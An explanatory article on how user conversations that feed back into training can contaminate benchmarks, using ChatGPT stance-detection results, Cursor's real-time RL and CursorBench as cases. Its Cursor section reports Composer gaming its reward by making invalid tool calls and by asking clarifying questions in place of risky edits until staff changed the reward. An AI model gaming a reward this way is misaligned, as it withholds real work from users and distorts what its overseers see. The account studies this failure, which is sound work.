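# Testing what language models can do when user data feeds their training

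## How language models are trained, released and tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Their developers release new versions several times a year, and researchers, customers and the developers themselves test each version to find out what it can do.

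Developers train new versions of a language model partly on what people typed into earlier ones, a cycle called the training loop. People type in test questions and many tasks that resemble them, so a new version's high test score may come from practice on similar material instead of an ability to handle something new. Whether it does depends partly on the stage of training at which developers added the users' text.

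### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer gathers trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), much of it from the public web. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. In symbols, the program searches for weights θ that maximize the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens; θ) over the whole collection. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a current family of open models, gives a figure of about 22 trillion tokens for some of them. The result of pretraining is a base model, which is fluent and knows a lot but has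 not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Conversations can enter the training data at this stage if people post them on web pages that the developer later collects, or if the developer adds its own logs.

Many developers now add a midtraining phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining data as more specialised, often code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with general pretraining text. Chat logs are already in the form of instructions, so they would need little editing for use in this phase.

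Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with the kind of response the developer wants. The prompt can come from a user's conversation, and the response from a hired writer or a stronger model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions WildChat, a fine-tuning dataset with over a million real exchanges between users and ChatGPT. How much a model learns at this stage is disputed. *Controllable AI* (2026) holds that fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has, while van Duijn and colleagues treat the question as open.

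In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of copying fixed ones. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour responses that earned more. Training aims to maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over the model's own outputs x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network to imitate their rankings and score new responses in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores responses by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Users can contribute prompts for reinforcement learning, and their ratings can form part of the preference data.

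*Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) describes an early training method in which OpenAI used customers' prompts at every step: the demonstrations, the rankings and the final reinforcement learning. The public records for current models are less specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex as possible training data but does not assign them to a training stage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but does not specify whose prompts they are.

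Developers also use tests to guide training while it is under way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between post-training (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and similar methods) and testing until the results satisfy them. *K2-Horizon* describes an evaluation of a nearly finished model that revealed several gaps, including poor performance with unfamiliar harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets the prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. The developers then added a last round of fine-tuning to close the gaps.

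Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which no material entered its training data. The cutoff can be very close to release: OpenAI gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the European market on September 3. Developers sometimes also publish an earlier date, up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable. Anthropic states that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. Whether a test could have been in the training data depends on the July date.

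### The model and the product around it

Once training ends, the weights are stored in a file, and chatting with the model does not change them. A chatbot can pick up a user's notation halfway through a conversation because the earlier messages are still part of the text it is continuing. If it seems to remember the user a week later, other software has stored notes outside the model and added them to the new conversation. A test question that someone types today can therefore affect only the weights of a later version, and only if the developer adds it to the training data.

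Most people use a product that has the model's weights as one component. The product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools such as web search, filters, and often a router that selects which of several models will answer. The developer can change any of these additions without retraining a model.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include examples of changes to ChatGPT that could affect test results. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its Standard and Light settings. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Someone who ran a hard test at the Extended setting in the first week of January and repeated it in the last week could have seen the score fall without any new training. In March, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking began getting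 answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT that month, and conversations that had started on it continued on a newer model.

A tester who wants a model that stays the same is better off using the application programming interface (API) than the chat window. Through the API, the tester's own software sends requests to a model by name. Some names, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, refer to a snapshot, a saved copy of the model that does not change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. A name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot.

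A model's behaviour can change slightly even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities) can change around a snapshot and cause minor differences. OpenAI also cautions in the system card for GPT-5.6, the document on testing and safety that accompanies the model, that the card's scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

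A frozen version is a model whose weights no longer change, whether the developer serves it as a dated snapshot or testers run a downloaded copy. Snapshots are available for a limited time. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retirements, gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, sixteen months after the date in its name. Versions used in chat products can disappear much sooner. In early 2023, Aiyappa and colleagues manually collected ChatGPT's responses to 860 tweets, decided to add a second dataset, and found that the version they had been testing was no longer available.

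### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with an agreed method of scoring. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right, often on a single attempt.

A chemist who looks at a model's score on a set of chemistry questions usually wants to know how it would do on questions of that sort in general, not just on those particular ones. The questions serve as a sample, like the thousand people in a poll who stand in for the voters. *New Report*, which introduced a statistical framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates two things a score could mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider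 population of similar questions.

Accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy across the wider population of questions need different margins of error. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on that run is exactly 80%. As an estimate for the population, that figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions even when the evidence for a difference across the population is too weak to be significant.

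The calculation assumes that the items are drawn at random from the population, as in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), and that the model has not seen them before. Machine-learning researchers traditionally tried to meet the second condition by training on one part of a dataset and testing on the other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that the test part serves as a fresh sample. This was in doubt well before chatbots, because researchers ran tens of thousands of evaluations on the same popular test sets. The problem is worse with language models, because developers train on so much of the internet, and disclose so little about what they used, that outsiders can rarely establish whether the training data included the test questions. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out test, whose items stay out of training and development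 decisions.

Adding test questions does not help if they were already in the model's training data. With 20,000 questions instead of 200, the interval in the example would shrink to about half a point on either side of 80%, but the model's score on new questions could still be far from 80%.

### Performance, capability and generalisation

Suppose a student prepares for an exam by working through last year's paper until she knows every answer. Her mark this year is her performance, meaning her score on one set of items under one setup. The examiners want to know her capability, which is what she can do across the whole course, including on problems she hasn't seen. Generalisation is success on problems that differ from the ones she practised.

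For example, a student who has seen last year's exam might be able to solve 60% of new problems from the course. This year's exam has 40 questions, 20 of them copied from last year's. She gets those 20 right and about 12 of the others, for a total of about 32, or 80%. A classmate who never saw the old exam but can solve 80% of new problems would also get about 32, so the total does not distinguish them. On the 20 new questions alone, she would get about 12 right and her classmate about 16.

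Contamination is the presence of test items, or equivalents of them, in a language model's training data. It resembles the copied questions in the exam but is harder to deal with, because examiners know which questions they reused, while someone testing a commercial model usually has no list of the test items in its training data.

Performance can also fall short of capability. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question. A model can similarly fail because of the format of a prompt or a restriction on its output. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Researchers who do this assume that the test has construct validity, meaning that it reliably indicates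 the capability it is meant to measure.

The training loop is a harder case than the copied exam because no test item has to appear in the training data. A developer might build a benchmark from real requests by a chatbot's users, which is sensible if the aim is to serve those users, and train the next version on other requests from the same people. The benchmark may be a good random sample of what these users ask, and its score a good estimate of generalized accuracy on such requests. But the model has practised on requests from that population, so the score alone is not enough to tell how it would do on other kinds of tasks.

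Testing a model on requests from the same users who supplied its training data may not be a problem for a company that only wants to know how well the next version will handle those users' requests. It is a problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about capability, because it is unclear what they can infer from the score.

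## How users' conversations return to training

Indirect leakage is contamination that happens when someone types test items into a product whose developer trains on users' conversations. For example, a researcher might test whether ChatGPT can tell which side of an argument a tweet supports by pasting in several hundred tweets from a public test set, each with an instruction. If OpenAI later trains a model on those conversations, its training data will include her test items.

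Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) called the problem "indirect data leaking" in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*. Researchers had commonly assumed that a model could not have seen a test if the test was newer than the model or only authorised people had access to it. Neither condition protects a test once someone has run it through the chat window of a model that the developer keeps updating.

### Four routes from a conversation to the weights

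The most direct route is to train on the conversation itself. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens recording how users interacted with codebases and software tools, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Neither company describes how it turns a raw log into training text.

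A tester's chat log may be more useful for training than the same test items on a web page, because the log also contains instructions for doing the task. Balloccu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Shi and Lipani in which fine-tuning on text from a task's domain, together with instructions, improved performance even though the model never saw the correct answers. They think developers very likely continue pretraining on such logs, but that is a guess about OpenAI's methods. They also doubt that a developer could filter out the test items. Testers surround items with prompts, cut them short, or change the wording to see whether the model can still do the task, so a search for exact copies would miss many of them.

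Conversations can also return to training through ratings. If a user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* also lists this kind of feedback among the material the company may use. Outsiders can only infer how either company converts these ratings into rewards. Cursor has published more detail about its rewards, which it derives from what users do after the model responds.

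Ratings can supply answers that the tester left out. Suppose someone types in a test question without its answer, the model produces several responses, and a person hired to rank them puts the correct one first. The reward then favours the correct answer. Aiyappa and colleagues suggested that this could be a weaker form of leaking questions and answers together, though they had no evidence that it had happened.

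Staff can also turn a model's failures into new training tasks. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers wanted reinforcement learning problems that even the best models failed. They specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environments. OpenAI invites API customers to share their evaluation data, which it says will "inform future evaluation and training of models". Neither company describes an employee starting from a particular user's failed conversation, but that is a plausible inference because such conversations are an obvious place to look for problems that models cannot solve. If staff do look there, the test items the model got wrong are the most likely to return as training tasks.

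Finally, a developer can use real material as a template for synthetic data, meaning training examples that software generates. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one such method, called feature deletion. An AI agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then restore the feature, and the tests check the result. Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor released in 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor says that these tasks are based on real codebases but not whose they are. Its terms would allow it to use code from some of its customers, so it may have used their code as templates, but this is undocumented.

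### Which conversations developers may use

Whether a conversation can take any of these routes depends first on the product's terms. Training is on by default for free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Users can switch it off, but this exempts only new conversations, so opting out after a test run doesn't exempt the conversations from that run. OpenAI also doesn't train on conversations in Temporary Chat, a mode that leaves no history.

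A user who has opted out of training still allows OpenAI to train on an entire conversation by rating a response in it. A tester who clicks thumbs-down on every wrong answer would therefore give OpenAI the items that the model failed. OpenAI mentions this exception in its current notice but did not in the version dated March 13, 2026. The current notice also lists Codex alongside ChatGPT, whereas the March version listed the video generator Sora and the web agent Operator. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change Codex's separate control for training on full environments.

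Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* of August 28, 2025 lets consumer users on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Permission covers new chats and any old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. A test item typed in late 2025 could therefore still be available for training a model in 2030, unless the user deletes the conversation.

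Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that even if users refuse permission for training, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which works to detect and prevent misuse. People who test how Claude handles dangerous requests are presumably more likely than most users to have their conversations flagged.

Google may use Gemini app chats and shared files to train generative models when the Keep Activity setting is on, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The clause says that turning the setting off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. Google also warns, in a notice last updated on October 26, 2026, that human reviewers read some of the data. Google keeps chats made in Gemini's Temporary Chat mode for up to 72 hours and does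 not train on them, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini update adds private Temporary Chats and smarter personalization*.

ConductAtlas recorded that Google changed its notice in March 2026 to allow it to use chats imported from other AI platforms to improve its services, including by training models. A researcher who ran a test in ChatGPT and later moved her chat history to Gemini might therefore give the test items to Google as well.

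By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data. OpenAI's exclusion covers ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. Anthropic's covers Claude for Work, its API, and access to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Customers can still opt in, and both companies may use feedback that customers submit.

When a model is tested inside another company's software, that company's terms also apply. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions if the user has turned off Privacy Mode. It may also share prompts with the developer of the model the user selected, unless the account was created before October 15, 2025. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor does not train on customer data.

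These terms establish what a company may do with a conversation, but a tester would like to know more. OpenAI and Anthropic describe steps to reduce or obscure personal or sensitive information, but neither mentions removing test questions.

### ChatGPT before and after a published test

A case from ChatGPT's first months shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether leakage has affected a score. On December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, Zhang and colleagues posted an evaluation of its stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a target. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in the following weeks. Aiyappa and colleagues realised that the newer versions could have been trained on the queries from that evaluation, so they reran the test with the same prompts.

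The main dataset, SemEval 2016 Task 6, consists of tweets labelled by stance. Aiyappa and colleagues used the tweets about Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and the legalisation of abortion. They reported micro-F1, which for this task is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), multiplied by 100. TP is the number of tweets that the model correctly labelled "favor" or "against", FP is the number that it wrongly gave one of those labels, and FN is the number of "favor" or "against" tweets that it labelled incorrectly.

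| ChatGPT version | Hillary Clinton | Feminist movement | Legalisation of abortion | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late 2022, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 79.5 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| January 30, 2023 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 |
| February 13, 2023 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

On average, the January version scored 12.46 points higher than the original, and the February version scored 6.1 points higher. The February version gained only 1.89 points in macro-F1, which averages the scores for "favor" and "against" instead of pooling their counts. Zhang and colleagues had also tested ChatGPT on P-Stance, a set of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. On that set, the February version gained just 0.74 points in micro-F1.

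Aiyappa and colleagues state that these results neither prove nor disprove leakage. ChatGPT may simply have improved. They somewhat doubted this because OpenAI's updates had mainly made the model more restricted and some users found it less impressive, but they acknowledged that this evidence was largely anecdotal.

The test setups also differed. For the January version, the team entered tweets by hand, about 40 an hour, and put many in the same chat, so earlier tweets could have influenced later answers. ChatGPT's answers became shorter as the hourly limit approached. For the February version, software opened a new chat for each tweet. The team tested each version on each tweet only once, so they could not estimate how much the scores would vary between runs.

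The drop between January and February is a reason to be cautious about the original gain. Aiyappa and colleagues understood the February releases to be mostly about speed, capacity and the new paid plan. If so, the average fell by more than 6 points without new training to explain it, and differences in setup could also account for much of the earlier rise. The P-Stance result also fits poorly with a simple leakage explanation, because the same published evaluation had exposed both datasets.

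Running the original version again under the new setup would have helped to separate these explanations, but OpenAI had already withdrawn it.

### How many test items researchers typed in

Many researchers besides Zhang and colleagues put public datasets into ChatGPT. Balloccu and colleagues searched for papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, between its launch in November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255 papers, 212 of them relevant. In 90 of the relevant papers, or about 42%, the researchers had used the web interface, where OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on what they typed. Together, these researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

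Most of these papers predate March 1, 2023, when OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT. Some researchers kept using the web interface until September, often because it was free. In the worst cases, they also supplied the correct answers, as worked examples in the prompt or by asking ChatGPT to grade other systems' output against reference answers.

The total of 4.7 million depends on several assumptions. If a paper did not mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its authors had entered the whole dataset. They also treated the dataset as a whole if the paper did not specify which part its authors had used, such as the training or test portion. Datasets treated this way contributed about 93.8% of the samples. Only about 5.6%, or some 260,000, came from portions identified as test or development sets. Pasting in whole datasets by hand would have been very laborious, but unofficial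 programs could automate the chat window, and many of the papers mentioned using one. Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that nobody had opted out of training, because they found no evidence that anyone had.

Other choices made the count lower. For 18 datasets that several papers used in different amounts, the survey counted only the largest amount, as if it included the others. It could not count the attempts that researchers made while trying out prompts, since papers rarely report them. It also left out everyone who tested ChatGPT without writing a paper.

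The total measures exposure, however one adjusts it. OpenAI received these items under terms that let it train on them, and nobody outside the company knows how many it used. Balloccu and colleagues cite the stance-detection study as showing that ChatGPT improved on benchmarks after exposure to them. The improvement did come after the exposure, but Aiyappa and colleagues did not conclude that the exposure caused it.

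### Real-time training at Cursor

Cursor has described its training loop in much more detail. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor had previously trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a real computer very closely, but the programmer using it is much harder to simulate accurately, and training on real users avoids that problem.

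Each of Cursor's training cycles takes about five hours. Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and the training program uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good.

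Cursor updates its model quickly because reinforcement learning works best on responses from the model's current version, a condition called on-policy training. If Cursor collected reactions for a month before updating, most of them would concern responses from an outdated model. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. The proportion of the model's edits that remained in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, they are good evidence that the training did what Cursor wanted for its customers, but not that Composer got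 better at other kinds of work.

Rewards drawn from users can also go wrong. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a valid attempt was likely to earn a negative reward, while an invalid call earned no reward. For example, if a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, the average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the zero for an invalid call. Training therefore pushed Composer towards making invalid calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

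The other, subtler problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and that part could not penalize it for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and write the code. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

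Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of gaming is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. This is reasonable, but users' objections reach the model only through Cursor's reward code, and in both of these cases the fault was in that code.

Fast updates also affect outside testers of Composer. At five hours per cycle, a two-day test run could span nine or more checkpoints, and its score would combine results from all of them. If the tester has turned off Privacy Mode, test items submitted on the first morning could in principle influence the weights by that evening. Cursor has not reported a case of this.

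### CursorBench

Each new checkpoint must pass tests that include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the code the engineers kept becomes the reference solution. Cursor renews the set every few months as developers start using agents for different work.

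The tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes from public repositories. The median task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. In one task, the agent gets a short complaint about an error message, a piece of code and a set of system logs, and has to work out that the error comes from a bug in a separate program that translates the code.

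Cursor also used private sessions because public repositories often end up in training data. Jain argued that drawing many tasks from the company's internal codebase reduced that risk. The technical report went further and described CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination".

In July 2026 Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data. CursorBench's reference solutions are code that engineers kept, so any snapshot taken after a solution was added would contain it. Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch results and removed the data for future models. On the public CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, it marked Grok 4.5's scores with an asterisk and warned that the model had an advantage of unclear size. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at its High setting, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at its High setting. This was contamination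 but not indirect leakage, because the code did not arrive through a user's conversation.

Cursor trains Composer for the same kind of work that CursorBench contains. The technical report describes reinforcement learning tasks chosen to reflect the most common ways people use the product, run in the same harness that customers use. Cursor also chose Composer 2's base model partly by measuring how well candidates predicted the text of Cursor's internal codebase. Composer might therefore have an advantage on CursorBench over other companies' models, even if it never trained on any of the benchmark's tasks.

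Outside results give little sign that CursorBench strongly favors Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares Composer 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With the rivals at their highest settings, Composer came third on CursorBench, with 63.2% against 64.8% and 64.3%. It also came third on an independent index of coding benchmarks, with 63 against 67 and 65. Composer beat both rivals on CursorBench when they ran at their default settings, but it also beat them on the independent index at lower settings.

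Cursor later replaced the tasks with longer and harder problems in CursorBench 4.0, which allows another check. All scores fell. Composer 2.5 dropped from 56.1% on version 3.2 to 27.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its High setting, dropped almost as much, from 56.8% to 29.4%. If Composer had benefited much more than Luna from familiarity with the particular tasks in the old set, its score should have fallen noticeably further. The comparison cannot detect an advantage from familiarity with Cursor users' requests in general, because the new tasks also come from Cursor sessions. It also cannot show how much the leaked code helped Grok 4.5, which is not on the 4.0 leaderboard. Its successor, Grok 4.7, is on the leaderboard, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives its score as 46.3%, but that model has a larger base and a longer training run.

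## Why a high score on returned data is weak evidence of capability

Composer practises on the same kind of requests that CursorBench contains, so a ten-point gain on CursorBench may not mean a ten-point gain at other work. The same doubt applies to any model in a training loop, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. A score supports a claim about unfamiliar tasks only if training did not favour the test's items.
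2. What people type into a product enters the training data of later versions.
3. Test items resemble what people type.
4. Training on such material raises the test score more than it raises ability elsewhere.

If all four are true, a rise in the score does not show an equal rise in capability.

### Seen and unseen items

A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect could be:

score = e·m + (1 − e)·g

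Here e is the share of test items that the model has effectively seen, m is its accuracy on those items, and g is its accuracy on the rest. The model has effectively seen an item if an exact copy or close equivalent in its training data left a trace in its weights.

Suppose a model has seen 40% of a test, gets 95% of those items right, and gets 50% of the others right. Its score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68. A second model has seen none of the test and gets 60% right. The first model leads by 8 points on the test but would trail by 10 on new items. Having seen about 22% of the test would be enough for the first model to tie.

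The inflation (the score minus g) is e(m − g), which is 18 points for the first model. If its predecessor had the same g and had seen none of the test items, the developer could announce an 18-point improvement even though the first model does no better on new items.

Outsiders usually know the score but not e. Assuming m is 95%, the table shows what a score of 68% would imply about accuracy on unseen items for different values of e.

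| Share of items seen | Accuracy on unseen items |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 68% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% |

Values like these are plausible. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small models from scratch, putting some benchmark questions in the training data and holding others out. A model with 774 million weights correctly answered 49.2% of the held-out questions and 81.3% of the questions that had appeared 12 times in its data. If those repeated questions made up 40% of a test and held-out questions made up the rest, the model would score 62%. A model twice that size correctly answered only 52.1% of the held-out questions.

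The formula treats g as fixed, but training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise accuracy on the others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where such gains extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks, and calls this shallow generalisation. If g rose from 50% to 60% on this benchmark alone, the first model would score 74%, and even its accuracy on unseen items would overstate how well it could do on a different test of the same skill.

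The seen items may also be atypical. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier programming problems were more likely to have equivalents in the training data, which would make the unseen problems harder than average. If a developer instead collects the model's failures for training, the unseen items would be the easier ones.

### What it takes to favour a test

Developers can inflate a model's score on a test without training on any of its items. If they build several candidate versions and release the one that scores best on a benchmark, part of its lead may be luck, which will not carry over to other tasks. *ConStat* (2024), which introduced a statistical test for contamination, therefore defines contamination as artificially inflated performance that does not generalise to real-world performance on the task, however it came about.

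This makes the first premise almost true by definition, so the remaining dispute is whether users' data produce such inflation. The premise as I stated it is slightly too strong, though. A score on favoured items can still support a claim about unfamiliar tasks if the tester knows how much the advantage raised the score. With good estimates of e and m, she could solve for g, at least for that benchmark, but people who test commercial models rarely have either estimate.

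### Do users' data reach training?

Developers can train on much of what people type into chat products, but careful testers use the API, and OpenAI does not train on API data by default. A researcher who writes a new test, keeps it private and runs it only through the API has good reason to think her items will stay out of OpenAI's training data. The argument that a high score is weak evidence assumes that the developer trained on the test items, which may well be false for her test.

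The API policy covers only the requests she sends, so her questions can still reach the training data in other ways. If the test is public, anyone can paste it into ChatGPT, as researchers did with many public datasets in its first year. Her own organisation may also have opted in to data sharing, because OpenAI gives eligible customers free tokens for the traffic they share. Even if her items stay out of training, other people's requests for the same kind of work can still get in.

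### Do test items resemble what people type?

Some prompts return word for word. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, receive responses from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again verbatim in January 2025. Including near-duplicates raised the figure to 9%.

Exact repeats at that rate would inflate a score by only about 3 points (0.073 × 0.45, with e at 7.3% and the other values from the worked example). Most of the concern is about prompts that are similar but not identical, and their number depends heavily on the subject. In one released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Training on Arena prompts would presumably raise a model's score more on a television trivia quiz than on a Middle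 English exam.

User prompts also change over time. Russian prompts made up 1% of Arena's traffic in April 2023 and 15.7% in December 2024. A test based on the earlier traffic would have had few Russian items, even if the newer training data contained many.

The third premise is therefore most likely to hold for tests built from recent use of a product and for famous benchmarks that people keep pasting into chat windows. It is doubtful for a private test in a specialised field, though even there a tester would want to know roughly how many specialists use the product for their own work.

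### One test among trillions of tokens

There are more objections to the fourth premise than to the others. The first is that a benchmark makes up a tiny part of a modern training set, so it may seem unlikely to affect the model.

Test questions can raise a model's score on them even when they make up a very small share of its training data. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, one copy of each of 10,000 questions added about half a million tokens to the 774-million-weight model's 15.5 billion training tokens, or roughly 0.003%. With four copies of each question, the model's accuracy on them was about 15 points higher than on the held-out questions. The researchers inferred from this that a single copy could raise accuracy by as much as 3 points.

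The same experiments also support the objection, because the models forgot the questions. One model with 124 million weights trained on some questions 144 times early in its training. It then trained on five times as much new text as a common rule (about 20 tokens per weight) recommends for its size, and by the end it did no better on those questions than on held-out ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports much the same pattern, except that a significant difference remained for the questions with 144 copies. The researchers suspected that this came from differences between their groups of questions.

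A test that leaked into early pretraining may have little effect on the final score, because the model sees so much new text afterwards. Users' conversations may affect it more, since developers can use them in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when much less new text follows. In a loop like Cursor's, the model may forget a particular request from March, but by then it has trained on thousands of similar ones from April.

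*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested this practice directly by fine-tuning the same base model on different mixtures of data and comparing its responses to difficult Arena prompts with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Without Arena data, the fine-tuned model won 23.5% of the comparisons. With a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Nobody could have inferred the MMLU result from the Arena result. However, MMLU differs from chat in format as well as content, so the model may have improved at other open-ended tasks that the researchers did not test.

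### Prompts without answers

Someone who pastes in a test question often leaves out the answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *TTRL* that a model can still learn a great deal from the question. They gave models mathematics problems without solutions. For each problem, the model produced 64 responses, and a program treated the most common final answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the responses that gave that answer.

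If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10%, the most common answer is the right one. Training the model to agree with that answer can push its accuracy on the problem from 40% towards 100%, even though nobody told it the solution.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained repeatedly on those same problems. This is an estimate of what deliberate training can do, and a few stray prompts in a chat log would have much less effect. No developer has said that it uses this method on users' conversations.

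The method also depends on the model giving the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes mathematics problems that a model could solve before training but not afterwards, and attributes this to repeated rewards for a common wrong answer. Leaving out the answers therefore partly protects a test, mostly on the questions that are hardest for the model.

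### Gains that transfer

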